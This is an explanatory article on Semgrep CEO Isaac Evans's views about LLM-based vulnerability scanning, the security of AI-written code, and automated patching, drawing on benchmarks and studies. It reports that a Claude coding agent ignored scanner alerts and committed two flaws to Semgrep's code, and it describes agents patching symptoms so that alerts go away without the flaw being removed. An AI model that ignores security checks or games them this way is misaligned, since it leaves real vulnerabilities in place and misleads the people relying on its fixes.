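# Isaac Evans on AI-generated code and the future of software security

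## Who is Isaac Evans, and how did he change his mind about AI as a vulnerability scanner?

Isaac Evans is chief executive of Semgrep, a San Francisco company whose software searches source code for security flaws. He holds bachelor's and master's degrees from MIT. According to WeAreDevelopers' *Isaac Evans*, he also researched binary exploitation (taking control of a compiled program despite its defences) for the US Defense Department and at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. He founded the company in 2017 with Drew Dennison, his college roommate, and Luke O'Malley. According to Yuan's *Semgrep*, a company profile for Contrary Research, it found its main product only after 2019. In 2019 Evans hired Yoann Padioleau, who had written a code-search tool at Facebook, and the team turned the tool into a free scanner. Evans has commented on AI and software security since 2023, and he sells the kind of product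 he recommends.

### How a scanner works, and why people ignore it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner does not allow. Application security, or AppSec, is the work of keeping an organisation's own software free of such flaws. One of its standard tools is static analysis (the trade calls it SAST, for static application security testing): a program reads source code without running it and raises an alert wherever the code matches a written rule. Semgrep's rules look much like the code they search for. Here is an invented one, with three lines of Python for it to check:

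```
rules:
  - id: shell-command-not-fixed
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This shell command is not fixed text
    patterns:
      - pattern: os.system($CMD)
      - pattern-not: os.system("...")

os.system("uptime")                           # no alert
os.system("ping " + request.args["host"])     # alert, and a real flaw
os.system("ping " + OUR_SERVERS["backup"])    # alert, but harmless
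```

The function `os.system` passes a command to the operating system. In the rule, `$CMD` stands for any expression and `"..."` for any fixed text, so the rule flags every `os.system` call whose command is not fixed. The address on the second line of Python comes from a website visitor, who can add their own command after it. The address on the third line comes from the program's own list, which outsiders can't change, so that alert is a false positive.

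Better scanners trace where data comes from before they raise an alert, but they still make mistakes. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a test program that puts a visitor's input and a harmless constant into the same lookup table, takes out the constant, and runs a command with it. Semgrep and CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, both flag the program because they track data into and out of the table without tracking which entry is which. In *Memoir* (2026), CodeQL raised 865 alerts on 120 Java projects. Manual checking showed that 95.66% of them were false, which means someone has to read all 865 to find the few dozen real ones.

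### From commentary to detection

Evans's company at first gave AI a modest part in vulnerability scanning. In an April 2023 first-person post about a funding round, Semgrep (2023) described a new feature that paired its scanner with GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text and code that can read, explain and write both. The scanning engine was meant to keep anyone from missing a critical flaw. The LLM added context from outside the code, such as whether the flagged file was only a test or whether the project's description called the project a toy.

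By January 2025 Evans wanted more from AI. In Semgrep's *Why AI-Powered Memories are the Future of SAST* (2025), he described a "major change to my belief system in 2023". In 2023 he had expected AI to dominate remediation guidance, which explains flaws and how to fix them, but doubted that it would go much further. During 2024 he came to think that LLMs could change how the scanner produces its findings. He now predicted that scanners combined with LLMs would make almost every existing product obsolete, including his own. Dennison had begun working full time on what the company would build if it threw away all its earlier work.

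His reason was the signal-to-noise ratio, the share of alerts that are real. Good advice on fixing a flaw is useless if the flaw isn't real. Evans estimated that engineers tolerate at most 10 to 30% false positives. Above that they tune out, and one false alert makes them doubt the true one that follows. A noisy enough scanner can therefore be worse than having none. He called this a napkin sketch, so the threshold is best treated as a practitioner's estimate.

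Suppose a scanner raises 100 alerts, of which 40 are real. Its 60% false positive rate is far past Evans's limit. An LLM then reviews the alerts and removes 54 false ones and 2 real ones, leaving 44, of which 38 (86%) are real. The engineers now have a reason to start reading the alerts again, but they will never see the 2 real flaws the LLM removed. The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't reflect that loss. A filter that removed 58 false alerts and 20 real ones would improve the ratio further, since 20 of the remaining 22 alerts (91%) would be real, but it would make the scanner much worse by hiding half of the real flaws.

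Evans wrote that security teams could already get above 90% by writing custom rules for their own code, such as one that flags any call to a super-user function without an authentication check before it. Few people have the skill or time to write such rules. Semgrep addressed this with a feature called memories. When a user dismisses an alert and explains why, the system saves the explanation as a plain-language note, and the LLM applies it to similar alerts, old and new.

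One customer in the private beta had a backlog of alerts for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The customer knew its internal services had protections that no scanner could detect. It wrote two memories describing them and closed 47% of the backlog, nearly 50 alerts. Another user closed 62 alerts with a single memory about cookies. These are anecdotes from unnamed customers, and Evans didn't say how many of the closed alerts were real flaws, so they are evidence that memories reduce work but not yet that they improve security.

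The change was also narrower than his prediction. Rules still raised the alerts, and the LLM helped decide which ones deserved attention. The following month, Evans (2025), in *Series D announcement*, explained why he was keeping the rules. He wrote that LLMs are non-deterministic (the same input can give different answers), opaque, prone to hallucination and persuasive even when wrong, and that they do better on small amounts of text. Static analysis can trace a flaw too complex for most people to follow, but it can then ignore a comment in the code explaining why the flaw is harmless. He proposed a hybrid of the two called Semgrep 2.0.

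The tone had changed a year later in Semgrep's *Will there be more security engineers in the future, or fewer?* (2026), a first-person post published on the company blog in March. It answered sceptics who object that LLMs are not deterministic with "Neither is a human security reviewer." It conceded that this is a drawback, but not one that will stop adoption. The post compared current models to an energetic junior penetration tester (someone who attacks a system with permission to find its weak points) who should come back only with proof that the attack works. It said that the old Semgrep was for humans and the next one "is for agents", meaning LLMs that work through many steps by themselves and use parts of the scanner when they need them.

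The reply is fair as a forecast about adoption, but it is less help to a team that has to run such a scanner every day. The best evidence on that point is Semgrep's own *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), which tested two coding agents, without Semgrep's tools, on 11 large Python applications and checked more than 400 findings by hand. Only 14% of Claude Code's findings and 18% of Codex's were real. On one application, three identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings. Many companies feed scan results, but not human reviewers' findings, into tracking systems that assume a flaw has been fixed when it disappears from a scan. A scanner that misses a flaw one day and finds it the next will therefore close a ticket and then open a duplicate.

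Semgrep went further in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model line with unusual skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Semgrep (2026) told customers "we think the traditional SAST approach is obsolete". (This is probably the message about the new models that Evans mentioned sending to customers, on 20 April in Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026).) Semgrep meant that the scanner was obsolete as a product that people use directly. In the same post, it praised the speed and guaranteed coverage of static analysis and promised to make models ten times better by giving them its engine as a tool. The LLM, which in 2023 had commented on flaws the engine found, would now find the flaws itself, using the engine to help it search.

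Evans stressed the continuity in Semgrep's March press release, calling the new products "the next chapter of that same bet". The bet was that the people closest to the code should define what secure means for it.

### Semgrep's own tests

Semgrep Multimodal is built on this idea. It is meant to find flaws such as the insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, in which an application takes a record number from a request and returns the record without checking who is asking. Anyone who changes the number can then read somebody else's data. A rule has little to match because the flaw is a missing check rather than a dangerous function. Semgrep explained in its launch post, *Attackers Can't Have All the Advantage* (2026), that its engine traces user input to sensitive operations and passes those paths to an LLM, which is used to judge whether an authorisation check is missing. The company claimed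 up to 8 times as many true positives as the base models alone, with 50% fewer false positives.

Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) followed in June with the benchmark's design. The researchers ran the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with different harnesses on open-source projects whose real flaws they had already established. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and when. One set-up used only a carefully tuned prompt, another used Claude Security, Anthropic's own harness, and a third used Multimodal. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, recall is the share of real flaws that the system reports, and F1 combines the two so that a low score on either lowers the result sharply. The last row of the table comes from a later run in August.

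| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, prompt only (June) | 71.4% | 12.6% | 21.4% | $0.77 |
| GPT 5.5, prompt only (June) | 68.8% | 9.2% | 16.3% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security with Opus 4.8 (June) | 63.6% | 12.2% | 20.4% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal with Opus 4.8 (June) | 69.4% | 43.5% | 53.5% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompt only (August) | 74.1% | 58.8% | 65.6% | $0.44 |

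Multimodal's lead had fallen from eightfold to three and a half times. Semgrep explained that it had improved the prompt for the competing set-up, which roughly doubled the bare models' recall. That was honest, and it means the March figure partly reflected a weak prompt. The June results don't show the halved false positives either. For every 100 real flaws in the code, the prompted model finds about 13 and raises about 5 false alarms, while Multimodal finds about 44 and raises about 19. False alarms make up a similar share of each tool's findings, but Multimodal raises more of them. At 31% false positives, it is right at the limit of what Evans thinks engineers will tolerate.

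The benefit in these results is therefore coverage, whereas Evans made a different argument in January 2025. According to Semgrep, models are good at assessing a given piece of code but bad at choosing where to look, and on their own they miss up to 90% of an application's endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests. The engine lists every endpoint, and the model then examines them one at a time.

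Ten days later, Semgrep tried models from other developers on IDORs. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports a surprising result for GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run. With only a prompt and a minimal harness, it reached an F1 of 39%, at about $0.17 per flaw found. Claude Code scored 37% or 28%, depending on the model it used (the text of the post gives 32%), and Multimodal scored 53% with Opus 4.8 and 61% with GPT 5.5. Semgrep concluded that the harness still matters more than the model, but warned that the results came from one run of one task on one dataset.

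The warning proved justified when Semgrep ran the benchmark again in August for *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results ...* (2026). GLM 5.2 fell to 26.8%, still ahead of Opus 4.8 but well behind the older Opus 4.7. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, did judge that GLM 5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. But the ranking changes too much between runs to show which of two similar models is better.

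The table's last row is more awkward for Semgrep. Claude Opus 5, with a prompt and no program analysis, beat every score Multimodal had posted in June, so two months of progress in models had outweighed the harness. The August results don't include a run of Multimodal with Opus 5, and the engine may well improve the newer model's results too. But there is less room for improvement when the model finds 59% of the flaws unaided than when it finds 13%, and the company's claim that the harness matters more than the model version needs a new test.

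### What outside researchers found

Evans's 2025 claim that an LLM can clean up a scanner's alerts has good independent support. In *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*, Agrawal and Ahi (2025) cut false positives from 225 with Semgrep alone to 20. In *QASecClaw* (2026), an LLM reviewed a conventional scanner's alerts and cut false positives from 560 to 64, while recall fell by 3.1%. Much as in the invented example above, the LLM removed many false alarms but also a few real flaws.

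Some of this evidence comes from the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of small Java test programs. Semgrep's researchers had objected in 2025 that LLMs have probably seen such collections in training. On the OWASP programs, four scanners together flagged over 92% of the harmless cases, and the best combination of model and agent software cut this to 6.3%. To address the objection, Xiong and Zhang also tested C and C++ alerts that postdate the model's training. The best agent identified 95.5% of the false positives among these alerts, compared with 36.4% for the same model with a plain prompt. The gain came mostly from letting the agent move between files and work over several steps. However, DeepSeek's model did better without the agent software, and the most aggressive filters also suppressed real vulnerabilities.

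Rules alone seem weak at finding unfamiliar flaws, which is consistent with the April 2026 verdict. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free edition of Semgrep found none of the known vulnerabilities in four WordPress plugins, while an LLM found three of the four, though not on every run. Four plugins is a tiny sample, and better rules might have found more, as noted in the study.

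The evidence is more mixed on whether static analysis helps an LLM look for flaws itself. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested eleven model configurations on pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, along with notes from an analyser. True notes raised accuracy by only 0.02, within the margin of error. This suggests that the engine contributes little to judging whether code is vulnerable once the code has been located. The result is compatible with Semgrep's benchmark, because Liu and Gao had already picked out the function to examine, and Multimodal's claimed advantage is in finding the right place.

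Liu and Gao also found that the models' detection of real flaws fell by as much as 19 percentage points when the notes contained a false claim that a missing safety check was present. When the notes contained a false alarm, the models usually checked the code, and accuracy never fell significantly. A memory such as "our internal service blocks these requests" is also a claim of safety, and it may be out of date or wrong. However, Liu and Gao did not test Semgrep's feature, and they used isolated functions rather than whole programs. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having a model check each claim against the code in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, with a smaller and statistically uncertain gain for another. That step is of limited use for memories, which are meant to supply facts that are not in the code.

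## Does he think AI-written code will make software less secure?

Evans thinks AI-written code will make software less secure at first. According to the hosts' summary of his 2026 interview on The Application Security Podcast, he expects a wave of new vulnerabilities and cleanup work, mainly because of the amount of AI-written code. He is more hopeful about the code's quality.

### More code, and for now worse code

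In his February 2025 funding announcement, Evans described security teams outnumbered 100 to 1 by developers. He warned that the ratio would get far worse if code volume grew as fast as the sellers of coding tools predicted. AI adds code rather than developers, so the amount of code per reviewer grows even if the ratio stays the same. If 100 developers each write 50 lines a day, their one security engineer has 5,000 lines to check. At ten times the output, that becomes 50,000 lines, which is too much for anyone to read carefully.

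By May 2026 he was saying this was already happening. In a Semgrep press release, he said AI-generated code was "flooding enterprise codebases faster than security teams can review it", and that this created an opportunity for his company. Industry figures show rapid growth. Veracode, which also sells code scanners, estimates that AI writes about half of all committed code, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026). Semgrep's *What Happens to Your AppSec Program When Going from Zero to 60k* (2026) cites a report by Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, in which the industry's coding speed doubled in a year.

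The clearest statements on the quality of AI-written code come from two first-person posts on Semgrep's blog, which Evans probably wrote. In April 2026, Semgrep wrote that models produce code "significantly less secure than the average developer". It described two significant flaws that Claude had committed to Semgrep's own code, but gave no measurements. A month earlier, Semgrep had predicted, without giving a date, that models could eventually write code that is more secure on average than that of today's median developer. Meta and OpenAI were already using its scanner to tune their models' output, and it expected many of the simplest kinds of flaw to disappear entirely.

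### Why safer code could still mean more vulnerabilities

In the March post, the number of new vulnerabilities equals the amount of new code multiplied by the flaw rate, which is the number of vulnerabilities in a given amount of code. If a model's flaw rate is half the average developer's but companies produce ten times as much code, they get 10 × ½ = 5 times as many new vulnerabilities. For the number of new vulnerabilities to stay the same, the flaw rate has to fall by the same factor as the amount of code rises.

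| Amount of new code | Flaw rate, compared with the average developer | New vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | the same | 10 times as many |
| 10 times | a half | 5 times as many |
| 10 times | a tenth | no change |
| 10 times | a hundredth | a tenth as many |
| 2 times | a half | no change |

The tenfold increase is only an illustration. If Cursor's doubling is closer to the truth, a model twice as safe as the average developer would be enough to keep the number of vulnerabilities from rising. Semgrep asked whether models might become 100 times better, but didn't predict that they would. If they didn't, a separate tool would have to check their output. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be betting on the need for a separate tool, which leaves room for independent security companies.

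The calculation assumes that AI replaces human programmers completely. Suppose instead that people keep writing as much code as before and AI adds nine times as much. If AI code has half the human flaw rate, the total number of flaws is 1 + 9 × ½ = 5.5 times the old number, which is close to the original answer. At a hundredth of the human rate, the total is 1 + 9 × 1/100 = 1.09 times the old number. It no longer falls to a tenth, because even perfect AI code wouldn't remove the flaws in the code people still write.

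A simple count also gives all vulnerabilities equal weight, though forging a line in a log file does far less harm than stealing every customer's records. The count includes code that never reaches users, but excluding rejected code would change little, at least in popular public projects. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, collected 37,623 pull requests (proposed code changes). Maintainers had accepted 71% of those from AI agents and 76% of those from people.

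Replacing old code matters more. The calculation covers new flaws, but attackers care about how many flaws are in the software running now, and that number falls whenever someone fixes or rewrites flawed code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) scanned files before and after 302,600 AI-authored commits (saved changes) and tracked the problems they introduced. Only 22.7% of those problems remained in the latest version. However, 89.3% of the problems were untidy code rather than bugs or security flaws, so this is weak evidence about how long vulnerabilities last.

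The same model may also have a higher flaw rate in a project that is already insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents carry vulnerabilities over from the surrounding code.

### Are newer models safer?

The evidence conflicts. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, the average model passed 56% of security tests. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* had put the figure at about 55%, almost the same as two years before. The best of the 11 new models, GPT-5.5, passed 68%, while the previous year's leader had passed 72%, according to The Next Web. Veracode tested the models without the agent software or human review that might catch some flaws.

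*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) did find progress. The study collected 100 answers from each of 32 models, in seven families, to each of 119 small programming tasks, and tested every program with an attack. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that both worked and resisted the attack than the oldest. Among OpenAI's main models, the share of answers that worked but were insecure fell from about 30% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results may differ from Veracode's partly because Veracode averages over a changing set of models, while this study follows each family.

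Among working programs written by Google's main models, the insecure share fell from about 44% in the oldest generation to 30% in the newest. About 30% of all answers were working but insecure in both generations, but the share that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The flaw rate fell by one third over two years of development, which is enough to offset a 50% rise in code volume but not a doubling.

Progress is also uneven. OpenAI's newest models sometimes write C code that reads past the end of a block of memory, a mistake that GPT-4o never made on the same tasks.

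Models score lower on larger tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study by Ilya Kabanov that the security company Checkmarx paid for. Four leading models produced working code on 83 to 95% of tasks, up from 44 to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24 to 36% of the leading models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. When Kabanov made the models list how an attacker might abuse the feature before they wrote the code, and review the code afterwards, that share rose to 47 to 56%, but this took four to five times as much computing.

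In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, deleted the flawed code, and asked six agents to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a real attack succeeded. The agents produced working code on 73.6 to 91.3% of tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%.

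This gap can easily go unnoticed, as it did when Kimi K3 had to write code that imports data from an uploaded archive. The model wrote 33 checks of its own, and its program passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked. But the program read the files with a default setting that lets an attacker use an uploaded file to make the program create objects of the attacker's choosing, and it failed all four security tests.

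Semgrep's own researchers reached a similar result in September 2026, which Katie Paxton-Fear described in a post on the company's blog, *Claude Opus 5.5 Writes Working Code but Only Half of It Is Secure*.

These percentages can't be used as the flaw rate in the March calculation, because the benchmarks focus on tasks where security is at stake and most ordinary code is less risky. They also don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Every task in Wu and colleagues' benchmark comes from code in which the original developers left a vulnerability, so the original code would score zero. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced that code from memory, including the flaw.

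### AI and human developers on the same tasks

A fair comparison gives people and AI models the same work. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects and had AI models write each one again from its description. They then ran Semgrep's free scanner on every version. The table gives the share of functions with at least one security alert.

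| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

AI did worse in Python and Java, while the results in C were mixed. Qwen's figure for C is low partly because 16% of its C functions were empty or too malformed to analyse. The models are also old. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and a small open-weight model for C. Scanner alerts are also not confirmed vulnerabilities.

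The result of the March calculation depends on whether "ten times the code" means ten times the lines or ten times the features, because the AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. GPT-3.5's Python functions were 1.4 times as likely as human ones to trigger an alert, but its code had 2.7 times as many flagged functions per line.

To avoid relying on unconfirmed alerts, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, ran C++ solutions to programming-contest problems and checked for memory and arithmetic errors. They found these in 9.3% of the programs written by three open-weight models and 2.6% of those written by humans. After they adjusted for code length and correctness, the AI programs had about twice the odds of an error. The human programs had already passed the contest's tests, so they may be better than ordinary code. A different tool, which searches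 mathematically for inputs that would break a program, flagged the human code more often.

AI agents also did better than people in Kraishan's data from real projects. Between December 2024 and July 2025, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. But Kraishan used simple text searches, which can't detect a missing permission check, and people may have given the agents easier work.

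The April claim that models write less secure code than the average developer therefore has reasonable support for older models in Python and Java, but much less for newer models or other languages. None of these studies compares a leading 2026 model with people on the same tasks, so it is hard to know how far models still are from the median developer.

### Which flaws fade and which return

Evans also expects different kinds of flaw. According to the hosts of The Application Security Podcast, he discussed how models are getting better at catching SQL injection while business logic flaws are making a comeback. A business logic flaw is code that works as written but permits what the application's purpose forbids. Here is an invented example of each:

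```
# SQL injection: the visitor's text becomes part of the database query
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# Business logic flaw: a customer can get the same refund twice
def refund(order):
    pay(order.customer, order.total)
```

A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as an email address makes the first query return everybody's orders. The flaw is visible in that line of code, and the fix in every program is to send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command. The refund function, like an IDOR, lacks a check, and only someone who knows that the shop allows one refund per order can notice that it's missing.

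Veracode's results support the first half of the prediction, but only for some familiar flaws. The Next Web reports that models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection but only 15% of those for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. Both flaws are well known and have standard remedies.

The second half has better support. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents wrote code that was both working and secure on 34.3% of tasks involving memory errors, 18.3% involving access control and 0.7% involving the exposure of private information. Careful programmers routinely add memory checks, whereas an agent can't learn from the code alone which data a customer may see. Still, agents that succeed on only 34.3% of memory tasks are far from eliminating even the easier flaws.

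Ong and Vikati (2026) found a similar pattern in 12 sessions with Claude and Codex. Scanners, including Semgrep, found no flaws in the resulting applications. Yet none of the applications limited how often a visitor could send requests, and only three rejected weak passwords.

Such gaps are harder to catch when the person instructing the AI isn't a programmer. Semgrep, not Evans himself, wrote in an August 2026 company post that product managers, marketers and interns now produce code with AI. Their work bypasses the ticketing system and has no assigned owner, and they may not know to ask for a security review.

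They may not ask the AI for secure code either. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for it, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of answers that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by only about one point. A similar instruction in Kabanov's study added 1 to 8 points on tasks set in real projects. Even with the reminder, the agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark almost never worked out which data to withhold.

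## What does he think automated fixing can and cannot do?

Evans thinks that software can take over the routine work of fixing vulnerabilities, but that fixing them one at a time will never make software secure. Since 2023, his company has moved from suggesting fixes for developers to making coding agents rewrite their own code.

### From suggestions to enforcement

*Using AI to write secure code with Semgrep* (Rao Dv, 2023) introduced Semgrep Assistant, the company's first GPT-4 feature. The tool commented on alerts and posted proposed fixes on pull requests, and the engineer decided whether to accept the fixes.

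Three months later, in *AI & Cybersecurity* (2023), Semgrep reported that 95% of users' ratings of Assistant were positive, or 35 out of 37. Users had rated only 16% of the 230 alerts on which Assistant asked for ratings, and Semgrep conceded that people might be more willing to report good results than bad ones. The ratings were for alerts that Assistant had called false, so they don't measure the quality of its fixes.

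Semgrep described its method for fixes but gave no success rate. When the company prompted GPT-4 for a confidence rating on a fix, the rating was almost always 70% or more. Semgrep therefore gave GPT-4 the old and new code in a fresh prompt and asked how likely the fix was to fail in particular ways, such as a syntax error or a missing change in another file. Semgrep combined the answers into a score, and customers could hide fixes that scored too low.

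By February 2025 Evans wanted a product that would "autonomously remove noise, commit fixes, and communicate with developers". Part of this arrived in May 2026, when *Getting Ready for Mythos with Semgrep* (Amador Artiles, 2026) announced the public beta of Autofix. Autofix opens pull requests containing finished fixes, which people can still reject. If a fix means upgrading an outside library, Autofix first checks whether the new version would break the customer's code.

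Most companies put their main security check in continuous integration (CI), the automatic tests that run when a developer proposes to merge code. According to the hosts' notes for The Application Security Podcast's *AppSec in the Age of AI*, Evans thinks CI is losing that central role. As replacements, he described long background searches for vulnerabilities and plugins that force coding agents to regenerate code until it meets the organisation's standard.

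Semgrep sells both. For the background searches, it extracts the relevant parts of a large program and has a model such as Claude Opus work out whether an attacker could exploit them. The plugin is called Guardian. At its launch in June, Semgrep (2026) argued that checks in CI come "too late", though it tells customers in Guardian's documentation that the plugin complements their CI scans rather than replacing them.

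### How the loop works, and where it can fail

Suppose a coding agent writes the orders query from the SQL injection example above.

1. The agent saves a file in which the visitor's email address is part of the database command.
2. The save triggers a Semgrep scan.
3. A rule matches the query, and Guardian returns the alert to the agent with a prompt to regenerate the code.
4. If the agent does so, Guardian scans the new version. The email address now goes to the database separately, no rule matches, and the agent carries on.

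The refund function would probably pass the first scan unless someone at the shop had written a rule for it. A flaw that spans several files could also get through. Semgrep's *Automatically secure the code your agents ship* recommends running fast checks during the agent's session and leaving heavier analysis, such as tracing data between files, to CI. This is how 95% of Guardian's scans finish in under 5 seconds.

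The loop can also fail at step 4. According to the same product page, Guardian "blocks" code that violates a customer's policy, but the documentation says the agent decides whether to regenerate that code.

Semgrep had already seen an agent make the wrong decision. In March 2026 TeamPCP, a hacking group that had broken into two of Semgrep's competitors, targeted the company. That month Semgrep found the two flaws that Claude had committed to its code. Claude had ignored the scanner's alerts about them. Semgrep told customers in April that its other defences had protected it and that its platform had then fixed both flaws automatically. It didn't say what the flaws were or whether the attackers had tried to use them.

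The company responded by moving from MCP to hooks. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to offer outside tools to a model, which then chooses when to use them. A hook is a command that the agent's software runs at a fixed point, such as after every file edit, whatever the model does. Semgrep (2025) had argued for hooks the previous December, on the grounds that security can't depend on an AI "remembering" to run a scan.

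Hooks guarantee a scan, but that solves only part of the problem, because in the March incident the scanner had already found the flaws. A hook can show the agent the next alert at the right moment, with an instruction to act on it. Stopping an agent that still ignores the alert requires blocking the file or the merge.

### Do AI fixes work?

An agent can get out of the loop by making the alert go away without removing the flaw. Semgrep reports that one customer prevents over 180 critical issues a week with Guardian, but it doesn't say how many of the fixes were correct. Outside researchers have measured how often other systems' fixes are correct.

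The 2025 baseline is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java projects without human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of them newly written so that the models couldn't have seen the fixes in training. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that for most teams, more than 75% of submitted patches were accurate, but for two teams only 32% and 23% were. The ranking is a poor guide to patching skill because the scores differed mostly according to which systems kept running. One system ran out of memory and never recovered.

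In *PatchBench*, a harder test, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, each with an input that crashed the program. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely matched the developers' own, which suggests that the models remembered them. The researchers therefore moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code. They tested each patch on related inputs that trigger the same flaw and checked that the program still handled harmless inputs correctly. In the table, a task is solved if the patch passed every check.

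| System | Stopped the original crash | Also stopped related crashes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Atlantis, winner of the 2025 challenge, with newer models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |

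The most common mistake was to treat the symptom rather than the cause. For example, the older benchmark includes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Mruby's compiler should pack the arguments of a function call into a list once there are 15 of them. A wrong number in the code sometimes prevented this, and another part of mruby crashed trying to read an ordinary value as a list. The developers corrected the number. The agent added a check just before the crash, so a similar call elsewhere still crashed, and some harmless-looking calls silently used the wrong arguments.

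Other patches removed too much. In a network-analysis program, one agent prevented a crash by deleting the entire feature that contained it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a subtler case in PHP's `range` function, which crashed on `range(9.9, [])`. A patch that rejects all mixed inputs stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept.

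Le and colleagues argue that a patch that hides the symptom and breaks a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. This is too strong when attackers are already using the flaw, since blocking even one route of attack helps. But a team that closes the ticket after such a patch has no reason to look at the code again.

The two studies differ on how much newer models have improved. Le and colleagues found that newer models were only slightly better at passing the tests that developers had written for their own fixes. In the *PatchBench* results, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent software raised the share of solved tasks from 42.3% to 58.2%. Checking only whether the original crash was fixed would have missed most of that improvement. Multiplying Codex's dollar budget by five helped much less, raising its share from 59.2% to 61.5%.

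These figures probably understate how well agents fix ordinary web flaws. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause was not at the point of the crash, whereas SQL injection has a standard fix that usually takes one line. Some newer web flaws are harder, though. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers applications that pass an LLM's output to something dangerous, such as a database. On average, 72.3% of the agents' patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. Many filtered out suspicious keywords but left the dangerous operation unprotected.

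### Removing whole classes of flaw

Evans thinks even perfect patches would not be enough. In February 2025 he said that a whole fleet of self-driving cars can benefit from the lesson of one crash, whereas companies often fix a software flaw in one place and leave the same kind of flaw in others. In *Why Developer-First Security Is About Guardrails, Not Gates* (2025), he recalled a security engineer at a major bank who had calculated that clearing the backlog would take more than 100 years.

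He wants to eliminate entire classes of flaw. For SQL injection, a company could give its developers a database function that always keeps the visitor's text separate from the command, and add a rule that flags any code that bypasses it. Writing safe code is then easy, and the company no longer has to wait for someone to find each mistake.

His slogan for this approach is "guardrails, not gates", which he credits to Netflix's security team. A gate blocks a merge until someone deals with an alert, while a guardrail points developers to a safer option as they write and lets them carry on. Semgrep's *AppSec guides, not gates* (2024) says developers must be able to override a guardrail, although security teams could audit the decision later. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, lists the piece under Evans's name.

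A plugin that blocks code looks much more like a gate. Evans objected to gates mainly because they interrupt people, and an agent loses only a few seconds, so the change is easier to defend than it seems. But an agent may respond to a false alarm that a developer could dismiss by "fixing" code that was never broken, and the patching studies show how easily a security fix can damage a working program.

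Evans has pointed to Android and iOS as examples of successful hardening. According to WeAreDevelopers' *Simple Steps to Kill DevSec without Giving Up on Security*, a summary of one of his talks, the price of zero-day exploits, which use vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, has risen sharply for both systems. Prices also depend on demand, so this is only indirect evidence that the hardening worked.

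Defence in depth is the backup for flaws that get through anyway. It means using several independent layers of protection, so that one mistake isn't enough for an attacker to succeed. Semgrep credits this approach with protecting the company in March. One of Semgrep's examples is the lockfile, which records the exact version of every outside library a program uses and keeps a newly compromised version from being added unnoticed.

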